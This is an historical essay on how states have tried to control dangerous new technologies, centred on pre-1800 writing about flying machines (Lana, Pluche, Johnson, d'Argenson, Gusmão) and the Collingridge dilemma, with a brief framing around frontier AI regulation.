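# Early attempts to regulate dangerous new technologies, from flying machines before 1800 to advanced AI

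## What can a state do about a dangerous new technology, and what counts as a precedent?

At least a quarter of a century before the first balloons, the marquis d'Argenson, a French minister, wrote that people would soon learn to fly. He expected robbers to threaten the kingdom's treasure and its women until it had a mounted police in the air (transcribed in Masure-Vetter, 2012, *Mémoires et journal du marquis d'Argenson*). Nobody had yet flown and no flying machine had hurt anyone, so it is hard to say what the king's other ministers could sensibly have done about the threat.

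Governments have had to decide what to do about the dangers of printing, firearms, steam boilers and atomic energy. They now face the same problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People who want the state to license, own or ban such systems can cite older technologies as precedents. The strength of each precedent depends on what exactly the state did, when it acted and whom it was trying to restrain.

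### The instruments

A state has roughly eight instruments for limiting the harm a technology does. The history of flight has examples of five: notice, liability, licence, ban and exclusive privilege. *The Unfriendly Skies* (Worthington, 2003), a short history of balloons and military aviation, covers the first four, and *A priestly project to fly*, from the Portuguese state archives (DGLAB), covers the fifth. Examples of the other three come from boilers and atomic energy.

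| Instrument | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Tells people about the technology and how to behave towards it | In 1783 the French crown warned the public about balloons and forbade interference with them |
| Liability | Makes whoever causes harm answer for it afterwards in court | An old legal maxim gave landowners everything above their soil, so a balloonist passing over it risked a suit for trespass |
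| Inspection | Sends officials to examine the machines and stop the unsafe ones | A law of 1852 had US federal inspectors test the boilers of passenger steamboats |
| Licence | Requires official permission before anyone makes or uses the technology | From 1784 French balloonists needed police permission to fly |
| Exclusive privilege | Lets one named person make or use an invention and penalises others who do | In 1709 the king of Portugal gave the priest Bartolomeu de Gusmão sole rights to a flying machine |
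| Ban | Forbids the technology, or one use of it, to everyone | In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years |
| State monopoly | Reserves ownership or operation to the government | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved the ownership of fissionable material to the federal government |
| International control | Gives ownership or supervision to a body above individual states | In 1946 the United States proposed an international atomic authority, which never came into being |

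The measures are listed from lightest to heaviest, but by two different standards. Up to and including the ban, each one mostly restricts private makers and users more than the one before. State monopoly and international control add little to those restrictions, since a person who may not own uranium is hardly affected by whether the government owns some, but they demand far more of governments. A state monopoly requires staff, facilities and money, and international control also requires a state to give up some of its own authority.

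Not everything in the table began as a safety measure. An exclusive privilege largely rewards the inventor, and it limits danger only as a side effect, by restricting how many people may build the machine. In his petition, as DGLAB describes it, Gusmão advertised a vehicle that could cover more than two hundred leagues, serve in war, reach the polar regions and bring the king glory. The notice of 1783 protected balloons at least as much as it protected the public, because villagers had just destroyed one with scythes and pitchforks. Liability could have stopped ballooning almost by accident, because the maxim about the soil, read literally, would have made nearly every flight a trespass. Worthington notes that commentators were objecting to this as early as 1815. The rule that eventually replaced the maxim gave the state control of the air and gave private travellers a regulated right of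 passage.

### Acting before the harm or after it

Regulation is anticipatory when someone proposes or makes the rules before the technology has done the harm they address, and reactive when the rules follow accidents or misuse that have shown the harm. Some recent writers on "responsible innovation" use "anticipatory" more loosely, for any organised exploration of possible futures, but here it refers to rules.

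Whether a law counts as an early attempt depends on the age of the harm, which can differ greatly from the age of the technology. Balloons were 116 years old when the Hague conference met, yet its ban was largely anticipatory, because airships that could carry a worthwhile load of bombs were only just becoming a prospect. Most environmental law has instead been reactive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes it as often stuck in "catch-up mode", trying to regulate products that are already in wide use and have owners and customers to defend them.

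In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why controlling a technology is difficult both early and late, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing that the harm exists or is coming and still being able to change the technology to avoid it. Collingridge thought that these two conditions seldom occur together. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling, 2018).

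His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen smog, lead in petrol or how driving would reshape daily life. Later governments could see these effects but found cars and their use very hard to change. The reasons are partly technical and partly political. Other technologies grow up around the first, so changing one means changing many, and people come to earn their living from the existing technology.

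Collingridge had little hope that prediction would improve, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, a property he called corrigibility. That means keeping several options open and, where possible, preferring many small units to a few huge ones. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* similarly recommends that regulators promote diverse and adaptable technologies so that surprises do less harm.

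Croy has a good objection to this advice. Corrigibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring it, or known that this was the mistake worth guarding against. So the advice relies on some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Croy thinks that foresight comes in degrees and that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

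The record since 1980 mostly favours Croy. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions suggest, and rich democracies have brought many risks under control. They did best where the way a technology causes harm was already familiar, even if the technology was new. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where the risks were hard to calculate but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of safety. This second group calls for some caution, because a few decades without a catastrophe are decent evidence that a risk is under control when smaller failures happen often enough to learn from, but much weaker evidence when the disaster in question is very rare. The article acknowledges that in its most extreme cases, such as early experiments in genetic engineering, people may simply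 have been lucky.

### The dates of flight

People who wrote about flight before 1783 were at the earliest stage of Collingridge's sequence, with no working machine to study. The dates below define what counts as early.

- **1670.** Francesco Lana de Terzi, an Italian Jesuit, published a design for an airship hanging from four copper spheres with the air pumped out of them, which Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* describes. It would not have worked. Copper thin enough to float would have crumpled under the pressure of the air outside.
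- **1709.** Gusmão received his privilege in April. In August he showed the Portuguese court a small hot-air balloon, which rose to the ceiling and which someone then had to destroy before it started a fire.
- **1783.** The Montgolfier brothers gave their first public demonstration of a hot-air balloon at Annonay on 4 June, the date in Villatoux and Dégardin (2001), in *La « folie » des ballons au XVIIIe siècle*. The physicist Jacques Charles launched a hydrogen balloon from Paris on 27 August. A sheep, a duck and a rooster flew on 19 September, and on 21 November Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier and the marquis d'Arlandes became the first people to fly free, staying up for 25 minutes by the account in Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*.
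- **1884.** *La France* flew, the first steerable airship in Worthington's account.
- **1903.** The Wright brothers flew an aeroplane, which is heavier than air.

The century from 1783 to 1884 matters more than it might seem to. A balloon is an aerostat, a craft that floats because it is lighter than the air it displaces, and early balloons went wherever the wind took them. Villatoux and Dégardin report that the academy at Lyon offered 1,200 livres at the end of 1783 for a way to steer them and received about a hundred entries, but balloons still could not be steered. In 1793 the French tried sending dispatches by small balloons at the besieged towns of Condé and Valenciennes, and a contrary wind carried intelligence meant for their own army to the enemy.

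"Flight" is several technologies with different dangers, and whether a rule looks early or late depends on which of them it was for. A robber who means to land on a particular roof needs to steer, as does an air force that wants to hit its targets reliably. A rule made in 1784 was therefore prompt for drifting balloons but a century early for the steerable machines that d'Argenson had in mind.

### Warnings, proposals and controls

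A warning, a proposal for control and an enforced control are easily confused. Lana gave a warning when he wrote that God would never let such a ship succeed, because it would disturb civil government and leave no city safe from attack. *A Century of British Aeronautics (2016)* gives the passage in an English translation by the scientist Robert Hooke, and in it Lana asks no ruler to do anything. A proposal must name something for the state to do. D'Argenson's air police comes close, but he wrote it as a forecast. Enforcement means that an official refused a permit, fined someone or seized a machine.

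Many rules get past the proposal stage without being enforced. The king did grant Gusmão's privilege, but a grant of sole rights restrains nobody unless a second person is trying to build the machine. The Hague ban of 1899 had more support. Twenty-five countries were represented at the signing, and Britain was the only great power of Europe to stay out. But the ban had no provision for inspection or enforcement. It lapsed after its five years, and most of the great powers did not ratify the renewal proposed in 1907.

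Probably no one can tell whether the ban worked while it lasted. The US War Department turned down the Wright brothers three times before it ordered an aeroplane in 1908, which suggests that armies gave up little by obeying the ban. Worthington reads the years after 1899 in roughly this way, as a short period when flight was alarming enough to prompt a treaty but not yet useful enough to make breaking it worthwhile.

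A warning is evidence of what people could foresee, and a proposal is also evidence that somebody thought the state could act. Neither helps much in judging whether a control works, which requires a case where officials enforced one against people who wanted to evade it.

### What makes a past case informative

Precedents can partly resolve Collingridge's dilemma, and he seems to have thought so himself. Genus and Stirling read him as accepting that experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes, even when they know little about the new technology. Croy gives the example of cars. Nobody in 1908 could say what the motor car would do, but the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990, after eighty years of experience with motor cars.

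Whether an earlier technology counts as a precedent depends on how similar it is to the new one, and an electric car resembles a petrol car far more than AI resembles a balloon. The similarities that seem to matter most are in the harm, the people or organisations that cause it, and the means of controlling them.

The harms of different technologies should be compared by how the damage comes about. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble for regulators better than the newness of the technology does. Gases that destroy the ozone layer were already in large-scale use when chemists worked out the danger in the 1970s, and both the science and the politics had to start from scratch. A bursting boiler was once a new kind of accident, but it kills people nearby and leaves wreckage to examine, whereas a seditious pamphlet does its damage,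 if any, through what readers go on to think and do. Boilers are therefore a poor guide to regulating printing, whatever the laws on each had in common.

The actors being regulated can differ even within one technology. The French licence of 1784 applied to individual balloonists, who were subject to the police. The Hague ban applied to states, which had no authority above them and were the most likely users of the weapon. Success in regulating balloonists would therefore be very little evidence that armies could be regulated. The number of actors also matters, because a regulator can closely watch a few dozen nuclear operators but not millions of gun owners.

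A government can best control a technology through a control point, which is a material, machine or skill that every user needs and few people supply. Public funding can serve much the same purpose. When biologists worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and later about experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, research paused while experts assessed the danger. These pauses were easier to arrange because the researchers depended on public grants. Funding loses most of its effect as a means of control once a technology is a product in private hands.

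A technology is also easier to regulate when it can be clearly defined. The same article groups artificial intelligence with nanotechnology and synthetic biology because each name covers many activities with different risks. A rule based on such a name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning for much the same reason.

Few old cases will match a new one in all three respects, and a partial match supports only part of a conclusion. An old case with similar harms but different means of control gives a reason to worry but little idea of what to do. If only the means are similar, the case may show that officials can run a licensing system, but not that the new technology needs one. Even a close match can mislead because of selection bias, if the cases historians remember differ from those they have forgotten.

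## Why did writers before 1783 think flying machines would be dangerous?

Before flying machines existed, nobody could learn about their dangers from accidents, so writers had to work them out from what such a machine would let its owner do. Four who did this were Francesco Lana de Terzi in a book of inventions (1670), Joseph Addison in a comic essay (1713), Noël-Antoine Pluche in a natural history for young people (1732) and Samuel Johnson in a novel (1759). None of them set out his reasoning in full, but they seem to have shared roughly the following argument.

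1. Walls, locked doors, mountains, seas and plain distance do much of the work of protecting people from one another.
2. Someone who can fly can pass over all of these.
3. A flyer can strike by surprise and get away before anyone can hit back or give chase.
4. Some of the people who got hold of flying machines would want to rob, kill or conquer.
5. So flight would leave peaceful people exposed to violent ones.

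People could make this argument long before anyone knew how to build a flying machine, because it doesn't depend on how the machine works.

### An airship over the city

Lana taught physics and mathematics for most of his career, according to Catholic Answers' *Francesco Lana*. The sixth chapter of his *Prodromo* describes an airship with oars and sails and warns that God would never let it succeed. Watson's *Three Prophetic Aeronautical Prints* (1946) calls this warning the first suggestion that aircraft might have a military use.

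In Lana's account, the crew of a flying ship could bring it directly over any city or private house and come down to land soldiers. At sea they could descend on a ship's sails, overturn the ship, kill the sailors and set it alight with fireballs. They could also stay out of gunshot and drop things on castles and cities without anyone below being able to strike back. This last point is Lana's main contribution to the argument, because a wall that an enemy can cross is still of some use if the defenders can shoot at him as he crosses, whereas Lana's attackers could stay out of range for as long as they liked.

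Lana believed God would stop the ship from working, because no government could keep order if it worked. The worse the consequences looked, the surer he could be that they would never happen. On this view, publishing the design did no harm and rulers had no need to act, since God would prevent the ship however many people read the instructions.

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz studied Lana's plan repeatedly and shared his fear. He wrote that if people could rise into the air, nothing could hold their wickedness in check. *Ready for Takeoff* (Tkaczyk 2007) contrasts him with Lana's English translator, Robert Hooke, who was much calmer about it. Hooke brought a Latin version of the chapter to the Royal Society, whose record of the *Latin translation of Lana's Prodromo Cap 6* shows that members heard it over two meetings in 1679. Hooke wrote that anyone who believed in all these terrible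 consequences might well agree with Lana, "but hold a little", and then disputed that the invention would do any great harm to the peaceful government of the world.

### Why the copper ship could not fly

Lana's basic idea was sound. A hollow sphere with no air inside can weigh less than the air it displaces, because only its shell has weight. In 1673 Hooke himself showed the Royal Society a vessel he had tried to make thin enough to float once emptied of air. The difficulty is that the shell must also be strong enough to withstand atmospheric pressure.

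*Vacuum Balloon* (Akhmeteli and Gavrilin, 2019) gives formulas that can be used to calculate how badly copper fails. A sphere with a radius of 3 metres encloses 113 cubic metres. A cubic metre of air weighs 1.29 kilograms, so the sphere displaces 146 kilograms of air. The shell can weigh no more than that, even if it carries no boat or passengers. Spread over the sphere's surface, 146 kilograms of copper would be 0.14 millimetres thick, not much thicker than a sheet of paper.

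The atmosphere presses on every square metre of this skin with about 101,000 newtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. If we treat the sphere as two bowls held rim to rim, the air pushes them together with a force equal to its pressure times the area of the circle between them (πR², where R is the radius), or about the weight of 290 tonnes. Only the copper at the rim resists this force, and its area is 2πRh, where h is the thickness of the skin, or about 27 square centimetres. The stress in the copper is therefore about 1,050 megapascals, more than twice what even hardened copper can withstand.

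The sphere would never get that far, because a thin shell buckles, or crumples inwards, long before the pressure crushes the material itself. For a perfect sphere the buckling pressure is

p = 2E(h/R)² / √(3(1 − μ²))

where E is the stiffness of the material, about 120 gigapascals for copper, and μ, about 0.34, measures how much it bulges sideways when something squeezes it. The answer is about 340 pascals, or one three-hundredth of atmospheric pressure. Someone pumping out the sphere would see it cave in after removing about a third of one per cent of the air, when it still weighed almost twice as much as the air it displaced.

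Wonders of World Aviation explains that Lana thought bigger spheres would make up for the thin copper. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its diameter and its surface only with the square, so a bigger sphere can carry a thicker skin. But the total force of the atmosphere on it also grows. Doubling the radius allows twice the thickness, which puts four times as much metal at the rim and four times as much force on it. The stress therefore stays the same, and so does the buckling pressure, which depends only on the ratio of thickness to radius.

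The design would have failed even with a better metal. Akhmeteli and Gavrilin calculate that even a perfect diamond sphere light enough to float would fail at about a fifth of atmospheric pressure. They think a vacuum balloon is possible if its shell is an aluminium honeycomb between two thin skins of boron carbide, a very stiff ceramic. In their computer model, this shell had a tenth of its lift left over for cargo and withstood about 2.65 times atmospheric pressure, though manufacturing flaws could use up much of that margin.

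Loyola University Chicago's *Francesco Lana Terzi, 1631-1687* attributes the ship's design to a fundamental error in physics, which is slightly unfair. Lana understood floating but misjudged the strength of thin shells, and nobody in 1670 could have calculated whether they would buckle. The practical solution was to fill the envelope with a light gas, whose pressure balances that of the air outside, so that the envelope needs hardly any strength. Leibniz suggested filling the spheres with something lighter than air, although his reason was that he did not believe a vacuum could exist.

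Like the early balloons, the ship would have gone wherever the wind took it. Its sails would have caught no wind, because a floating craft moves with the air around it. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series about technology, discusses the same mistake in an airship imagined by a later writer, Zamagna. Lana's oars would have worked little better, so his crew could not have stopped above a city of its choice.

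### Wings that anyone could own

Lana's ship would have needed a crew and a lot of copper. Addison and Pluche imagined a much cheaper way to fly, so they worried more about neighbours than armies.

By 1713 schemes for flying were familiar enough to make fun of. An essay in no. 112 of *The Guardian*, a London daily, reprinted in *The Works Of The Right Honourable Joseph Addison, Esq* (1721), contains a letter from an inventor who calls himself Daedalus. He flutters about his room for two or three hours every morning and can already fly as well as a turkey cock. He plans to take off from the dragon on Bow steeple at the next public thanksgiving, but first he wants a patent that would make it punishable by death to fly with wings made by anyone else. Gusmão had received a real privilege for a flying machine four years earlier.

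The paper's fictional editor, Mr Ironside, replies that he will prevent anyone from flying in his time. His objections are nearly all about sex. Lovers would meet at midnight on top of the Monument, and young men would fly in at garret windows. A jealous husband might clip his wife's wings, but other men would still hover over the house.

Addison was plainly joking, but he noticed things that the serious writers missed. One was that a tradesman who could not keep a coach for his wife could afford her a pair of wings. Flight would then spread beyond the Court and the rich, and watching everyone in the air would be hopeless. He also saw that walls keep people in. Lists of a new technology's dangers can include things that mainly threaten the people in charge. Much of Ironside's alarm, for example, is about wives and daughters who could leave whenever they liked, which is a harm only if husbands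 and fathers ought to be able to stop them.

*Spectacle de la Nature*, by the French priest Noël-Antoine Pluche, is more earnest and was widely read. According to the biographical entry *Pluche, Antony*, it was translated into perhaps every European language and was nowhere more popular than in England. In the book, a count, a countess, a prior and a student on holiday, the Chevalier, meet in the country to talk about nature. When they discuss birds, the Chevalier suggests that people could learn to fly by copying them. The Prior grants that people seem to have what they need, with arms and legs to supply the motion and feathers, linen and oil to make the wings. But every attempt has failed, and he believes God has put an obstacle in the way for everyone's good, because flying would be "the greatest Calamity that could happen to Society".

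The Count explains that the calamity would be theft. Thieves with weapons to force open a house and wings to carry off the goods could come by day or night, and nobody could catch them. He expects every poor and godless person to become such a thief. Like Lana's attackers, these thieves would be safe from guns, but they would also be safe from the law. This may be the strongest point in the argument, because fear of punishment probably protects most houses better than their doors do. A burglar with wings would still have to break a lock or a shutter, but he would have much less reason to fear punishment.

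The Prior then says that everyone else would have to abandon the cities and the countryside and live in caves or on inaccessible rocks, coming down now and then to snatch food. He exaggerates, but he recognizes that precautions can do more harm than the attacks they guard against, and that they harm even people who have never been robbed.

By now the Countess is frightened, and she curses in advance anyone who tries to make flying practicable. The Count reassures her that flying is as impossible as perpetual motion, because a hollow machine big enough to hold a man in balance with the air would be too large and cumbersome. He was right about the size. To float, a person of 70 kilograms must displace at least 54 cubic metres of air, which takes a sphere 4.7 metres across, not counting the weight of the machine. But the size did not make flying impossible, and two men crossed Paris under a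 very large balloon fifty-one years after the book came out.

### The case for flying

The Chevalier defends his idea in only a few sentences. He says flying would save a great deal of labour and let people find out what they wanted to know sooner. Once somebody had built a small machine, they would soon build a larger one, which could carry merchandise as well as people. He has just started on commerce when the Prior interrupts, compliments him on his insight and tells him that the advantages would not make up for the disorders flying would cause.

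The only reason the Prior gives for thinking so is the disorders themselves. The Chevalier never denies that thieves would fly. They disagree about whether the gains to a great many honest travellers and merchants would outweigh the losses to the victims of thieves, but neither tries to estimate the gains or the losses. Pluche may have made the debate slightly unfair by giving one side to a schoolboy and the other to two grown men, but the schoolboy's case is reasonable.

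Other people also argued that flying would be useful. Bishop John Wilkins, who taught Hooke at Oxford, wrote in 1648 that no imaginable invention could be of greater benefit to the world, in a passage that Tkaczyk quotes. Addison has Daedalus promise that roads would last longer, families would save on coaches and horses, and people would get more done in seventy years than they now could in a thousand. Even Ironside admits that people would do much more business.

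These benefits come from the same ability as the dangers. A machine that can carry cloth over a mountain can also carry soldiers over it, and no design change will allow one and prevent the other. Keeping the trade while preventing raids therefore requires controlling who gets the machine.

### Johnson's inventor and his secret

In *Rasselas* (1759), Johnson gave this idea to an inventor who wants to keep flight for himself and one friend. Prince Rasselas wants to leave the Happy Valley, a luxurious retreat shut in by mountains. In the sixth chapter, *A Dissertation on the Art of Flying*, the inventor, who has already made fans and a water-raising wheel for the palace, offers to build wings modelled on a bat's.

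The prince raises sensible doubts. He says that swimming soon tires the strongest limbs, and flying looks like harder work. He has heard that breathing is difficult on high mountains, yet a fall from them can easily kill, so a flyer might be in danger of falling to his death from any height where he could breathe. The inventor replies that gravity will weaken as they climb, until a man can float without effort, and he describes the pleasure of watching the whole earth turn below and tracing the course of the Nile. But he will do the work only if Rasselas keeps the art secret and never asks him to make wings for anyone but the two of them.

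Rasselas objects that people should use every skill for the good of all, since everyone has received help from others and should repay it. The inventor replies that he would gladly teach everyone to fly if everyone were virtuous, but that good people would have no security if bad ones could attack from the sky whenever they pleased. He warns that walls, mountains and seas would not stop a flying army. Raiders from the north could land in the capital of a rich country, and even the Happy Valley could be invaded.

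Johnson states outright that the danger comes from the character of the people who fly, which the other writers mostly assumed. He also extends the argument from houses and cities to whole nations that rely on a sea or a mountain range for protection.

Secrecy is a poor answer to the problem, though. The inventor got his design by studying animals that anybody can watch, so if it had worked, another mechanic could have found it the same way. The plan also requires both people who share the secret to be good and stay good. The inventor himself hopes to rise "beyond the malice and pursuit of man", and Pluche's thieves want much the same thing.

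The inventor's secrecy is never tested, because his machine fails. After a year's work he leaps from a promontory and drops into the lake, where his wings keep him afloat until the prince pulls him out. Johnson is mocking the inventor's confidence, since he has taken great care to prevent the misuse of a machine that does not fly. But Johnson does not ridicule the fear itself, and it is hard to tell how far he shared it.

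### Weak points in the argument

Most of these writers imagine a world where attackers can fly and everyone else carries on as before. Lana's cities have guns and his ships have sails, but none of them has its own airship. Pluche's Prior imagines people responding, but only by hiding. Only Addison imagines a flying guard, joking that an old woman would fly close behind every heiress to protect her.

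If defenders could fly too, the third premise would be much weaker, because they could chase a raider or wait for him to land. The conclusion could still hold, since an attacker can pick his time and place while the defenders have to watch everywhere, but nobody could say how bad things would get without some idea of what defence would cost. The danger also depends on who would own the machines. Lana's version requires only a few ships, which a prince might build, whereas the Count's requires thousands of thieves with wings, and a measure that worked against one threat might do nothing about the other.

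The texts' remedies are weaker than their argument that flying would be dangerous. Lana and the Prior rely on God and the Count relies on physics, neither of which would help once somebody had flown. Ironside promises to stop all flying but doesn't say how. Apart from the patent that Daedalus wants for his own profit, none of the four texts proposes anything a ruler could do. This is not very surprising, because people who expect a machine to fail have little reason to draft rules for it.

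## Who proposed state control of flight before 1800?

Unlike Lana and Pluche, the marquis d'Argenson expected flying machines to work. So did Bartolomeu de Gusmão, who asked the king of Portugal for a privilege in 1709, and two Frenchmen who wrote after the first balloons, the general Resnier de Goué and the judge François-Joseph L'Ange. All four saw a role for the state, but they disagreed about what it was. D'Argenson foresaw police chasing flying criminals, Gusmão wanted the law to keep other people out of the air, and Resnier and L'Ange wanted governments to have their own armed flyers.

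### D'Argenson's police in the air

D'Argenson became a councillor of state in 1720 and was foreign minister from 1744 until he fell from favour in 1747. He also grew up close to policing, since his father took charge of the Paris police in 1697, when d'Argenson was about three. He wrote about flight in his private notes, which, as Masure-Vetter points out, he did not intend to publish.

In the note, which is only a few paragraphs long, d'Argenson admits that people will call the idea mad, but says he is convinced that flight is one of the next discoveries, perhaps one for his own century. He predicts that people will travel quickly and in comfort, and that big flying ships will carry goods. There will be armies in the air, and France's fortifications will become useless. Robbers and seducers will have the advantage until the kingdom sets up *maréchaussées* (the mounted police of the countryside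 and main roads) in the air and clips the wings of "the impudent and the bandits". Gunners will learn to shoot at flying targets, and the kingdom will need a new secretary of state for aerial forces.

D'Argenson was not the first to fear flying thieves, and he may well have read Pluche's dialogue. But he thought about them as an administrator would. He expected a dangerous period after the first flights, which would end once the police could fly too. After that, the kingdom would presumably live with flying robbers as it already lived with highwaymen. Lana's airship was frightening because nobody on the ground could hit it, but d'Argenson assumed that gunners would learn to hit flying machines with practice.

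D'Argenson doesn't explain how the air police would work, and the comparison with the maréchaussée makes it sound easier than it would have been. Mounted police can watch a few roads, bridges and inns, but a flyer doesn't need any of these. An air patrol would need machines at least as fast as the robbers' and a way to know where to look. It might have caught more thieves by staying on the ground, since thieves have to land somewhere and sell what they stole. Clipping wings is more promising if d'Argenson meant it literally, because a robber would lose both a costly machine and the ability to fly.

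These police would have left honest flyers alone, and d'Argenson's note does not require anyone to get permission to build or fly a machine. The new ministry would not have changed that. Merchants owned ships even though France had a secretary of state for the navy, so they could presumably have owned the flying cargo ships too.

D'Argenson knew of a more cautious way to deal with something new and risky. In October 1754 he recorded a decree that set up a body of physicians, surgeons and apothecaries to examine new medicines and certify them. He approved of the decree. The finance minister behind it had also just freed the grain trade, and d'Argenson praised him as a friend of liberty. A similar panel could have examined flying machines before anyone took off in them, but d'Argenson didn't suggest one in his note on flight.

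### How serious was he?

The note ends with a joke. D'Argenson writes that somebody recently sent the Academy a paper about something similar, and that a M. Hérault was protecting its author. Perhaps, he adds, Hérault is already angling for the fifth post of secretary of state. René Hérault was then head of the Paris police. The king had four secretaries of state, so the fifth post was the one for aerial forces that d'Argenson had just invented. (The French leaves it slightly unclear whether Hérault or the inventor is after the job, but the joke works much better if it is Hérault.)

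So the air ministry is at least partly meant to mock an ambitious official, but d'Argenson spends about half of the note on how to build the machine, so the whole note shouldn't be read as mockery. He suggests copying the soap bubble and adding wings for steering, or pumping the air out of a vast ball of some very light material, which is Lana's sphere with a better shell. He has also seen children tie a cat to a kite, and he thinks a larger kite could carry men and provisions. He tells anyone who laughs that the first sailor must have seemed just as mad.

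He was probably serious that flight was coming, and about half serious about the arrangements. As far as the note shows, he did nothing to bring them about, and he kept the paragraph to himself, so it can't have influenced policy much. The note is good evidence that an experienced official could see flight as a policing problem, but much weaker evidence that anyone in the French government was preparing for one.

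### When did he write it?

D'Argenson's note is undated, and the edition that Masure-Vetter transcribes appeared in 1857-58, more than seventy years after the first balloons. An earlier edition of his writings came out in 1785, but people were already flying by then, so no printed edition can prove that he foresaw anything. The heading, "Invention des Ballons", looks like an editor's addition, because d'Argenson himself writes of a ball, never a balloon.

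The note's contents are better evidence of its date. It doesn't mention hot air or hydrogen, the two methods that worked in 1783, and a later forger would probably have included them. The joke about Hérault's ambitions narrows the date further. Hérault ran the Paris police from 1725 to the end of 1739 and died in 1740, after which the joke would have had no point. If the joke is genuine, d'Argenson wrote the note by 1740, more than forty years before the Montgolfiers' balloons.

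Jules Duhem, a historian of early military aviation, suggested 1738. According to Villatoux and Dégardin, he thought d'Argenson was reacting to news from Portugal of Gusmão's experiments. The year fits well, but his explanation is doubtful because the experiments were twenty-nine years old by then and d'Argenson mentions a more recent prompt, the paper sent to the Academy. Duhem could still be right if that paper described what Gusmão had done.

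### Gusmão's petition

Gusmão was twenty-three when he asked John V for sole rights to his flying machine. José da Cunha Brochado, a Portuguese diplomat, described the request in a letter of 13 April 1709, printed in Taunay's *Bartholomeu de Gusmão e a sua prioridade aerostatica* (1938). Brochado was amused, writing that Portugal had so few men who could get about by sea and land, and now it had one who wanted to go by air, at 200 leagues (well over a thousand kilometres) a day. Gusmão also wanted rewards from the king once the machine worked.

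John V made his decision before anyone had seen the machine fly. He first sent the petition to the Desembargo do Paço, a high royal tribunal that advised him on such requests, and Brochado reports that its advice was favourable. Having powerful friends may also have helped Gusmão, who was staying in the house of one of them, the marquis of Fontes.

DGLAB dates the grant to 17 April, while NCultura, a Portuguese website, dates the royal charter to 19 April and adds that the king paid for the work. Both dates may be right, if the king made his decision on the 17th and his clerks issued the charter two days later. Gusmão had received an earlier privilege in separate stages: a council recommended it in November 1706, and the charter followed in April 1707.

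Gusmão may also have given the king a public safety reason. In the version of the petition that historians usually quote, he warns that the machine would encourage crime, because criminals could count on escaping to another kingdom. To prevent this, he proposes that only one person, under the king's orders, be allowed to fly. Anyone who flew without permission from Gusmão or his heirs would lose all their property, and the king's reply adds the death penalty. If this is accurate, Addison was hardly exaggerating when he had Daedalus ask for the same punishment.

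The wording is somewhat uncertain. The printed pamphlet, Gusmão's *Petição*, is dated 1774, but the bibliographer Innocencio da Silva objected that the printer had not yet set up his press by then. Brochado, writing within days of the events, mentions the privilege and the rewards but not the criminals. He may have left them out, since his account is brief and he was mainly enjoying the story.

### Safety or money?

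If Gusmão did make the argument about criminals, it was a reasonable one. A king's officers could not follow a thief into Spain, and a machine that crossed the border in hours would have made escape much easier. Confining flight to one known person would also have made enforcement simple. Anyone else in the air would be breaking the law, so officers would not have had to tell robbers from honest travellers, as d'Argenson's police would have.

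It was also what an inventor who wanted a monopoly would say. Gusmão had sought exclusive rights before, for an invention that posed no such danger. As a student in Brazil he built a device that raised water about a hundred metres to supply his seminary. Taunay, who admired him greatly, could not work out how it did so. The city council of Bahia let him charge 400,000 réis to every sugar-mill owner who used it, and in 1706 he asked the king to extend this to the whole of Brazil. He argued that the device was useful, that it had taken him a great deal of work, and that a reward would encourage him to look for other useful secrets. The king agreed.

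Cambeses Júnior, in *Bartolomeu Lourenço de Gusmão*, says that Gusmão also left drawings and details out of the petition so that nobody could steal the invention. A ridiculous picture of the machine nevertheless went round Europe, showing a bird-headed ship, the Passarola, with magnets and a telescope on board. Taunay once blamed the picture on Gusmão's enemies, but he changed his mind after learning of an Italian book of 1720 in which the marquis of Fontes testified that Gusmão had drawn it himself to get rid of curious visitors. Such secrecy could protect the public, as the inventor in Johnson's *Rasselas* hoped, but it protects a business just as well.

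The terms about permission and heirs are the strongest reason to doubt that safety came first. If only a trustworthy person should fly, it makes little sense to let that person sell permission to others or leave the right to his children. A king who worried mainly about criminals could have kept the machine for the crown and paid Gusmão a pension, but Gusmão does not seem to have suggested this. He probably did care about the danger, but cited it to support a request he would have made anyway. His argument could still be right, but the king had reason to ask whether a narrower privilege, or none, would have kept the public just as safe.

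By Cambeses Júnior's account, the balloon that rose towards the palace ceiling was the second of three that Gusmão tried that August. The first had caught fire indoors two days earlier. The third flew freely in a courtyard, struck the cornice of a church tower, fell and burned. All three were small globes with a flame inside, and none could have carried a fugitive, so there was no human flight for the king to control. The real danger at the trials was fire, and granting one man the sole right to fly did nothing to reduce it.

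### A world republic with wings

After the first balloon flights, people with ideas about the state's role in flight mostly wanted the state to use it. In a 1784 essay quoted by Villatoux and Dégardin, the abbé Bertholon imagined a bold soldier dropping fire from a balloon onto ships and powder magazines. He called this perhaps the most fearsome method yet produced by the "infernal art" of killing people, and asked what anyone could do against it. But he was just as interested in landing troops in besieged towns and evacuating important people from them, and the quoted passages contain no proposal to restrict balloons.

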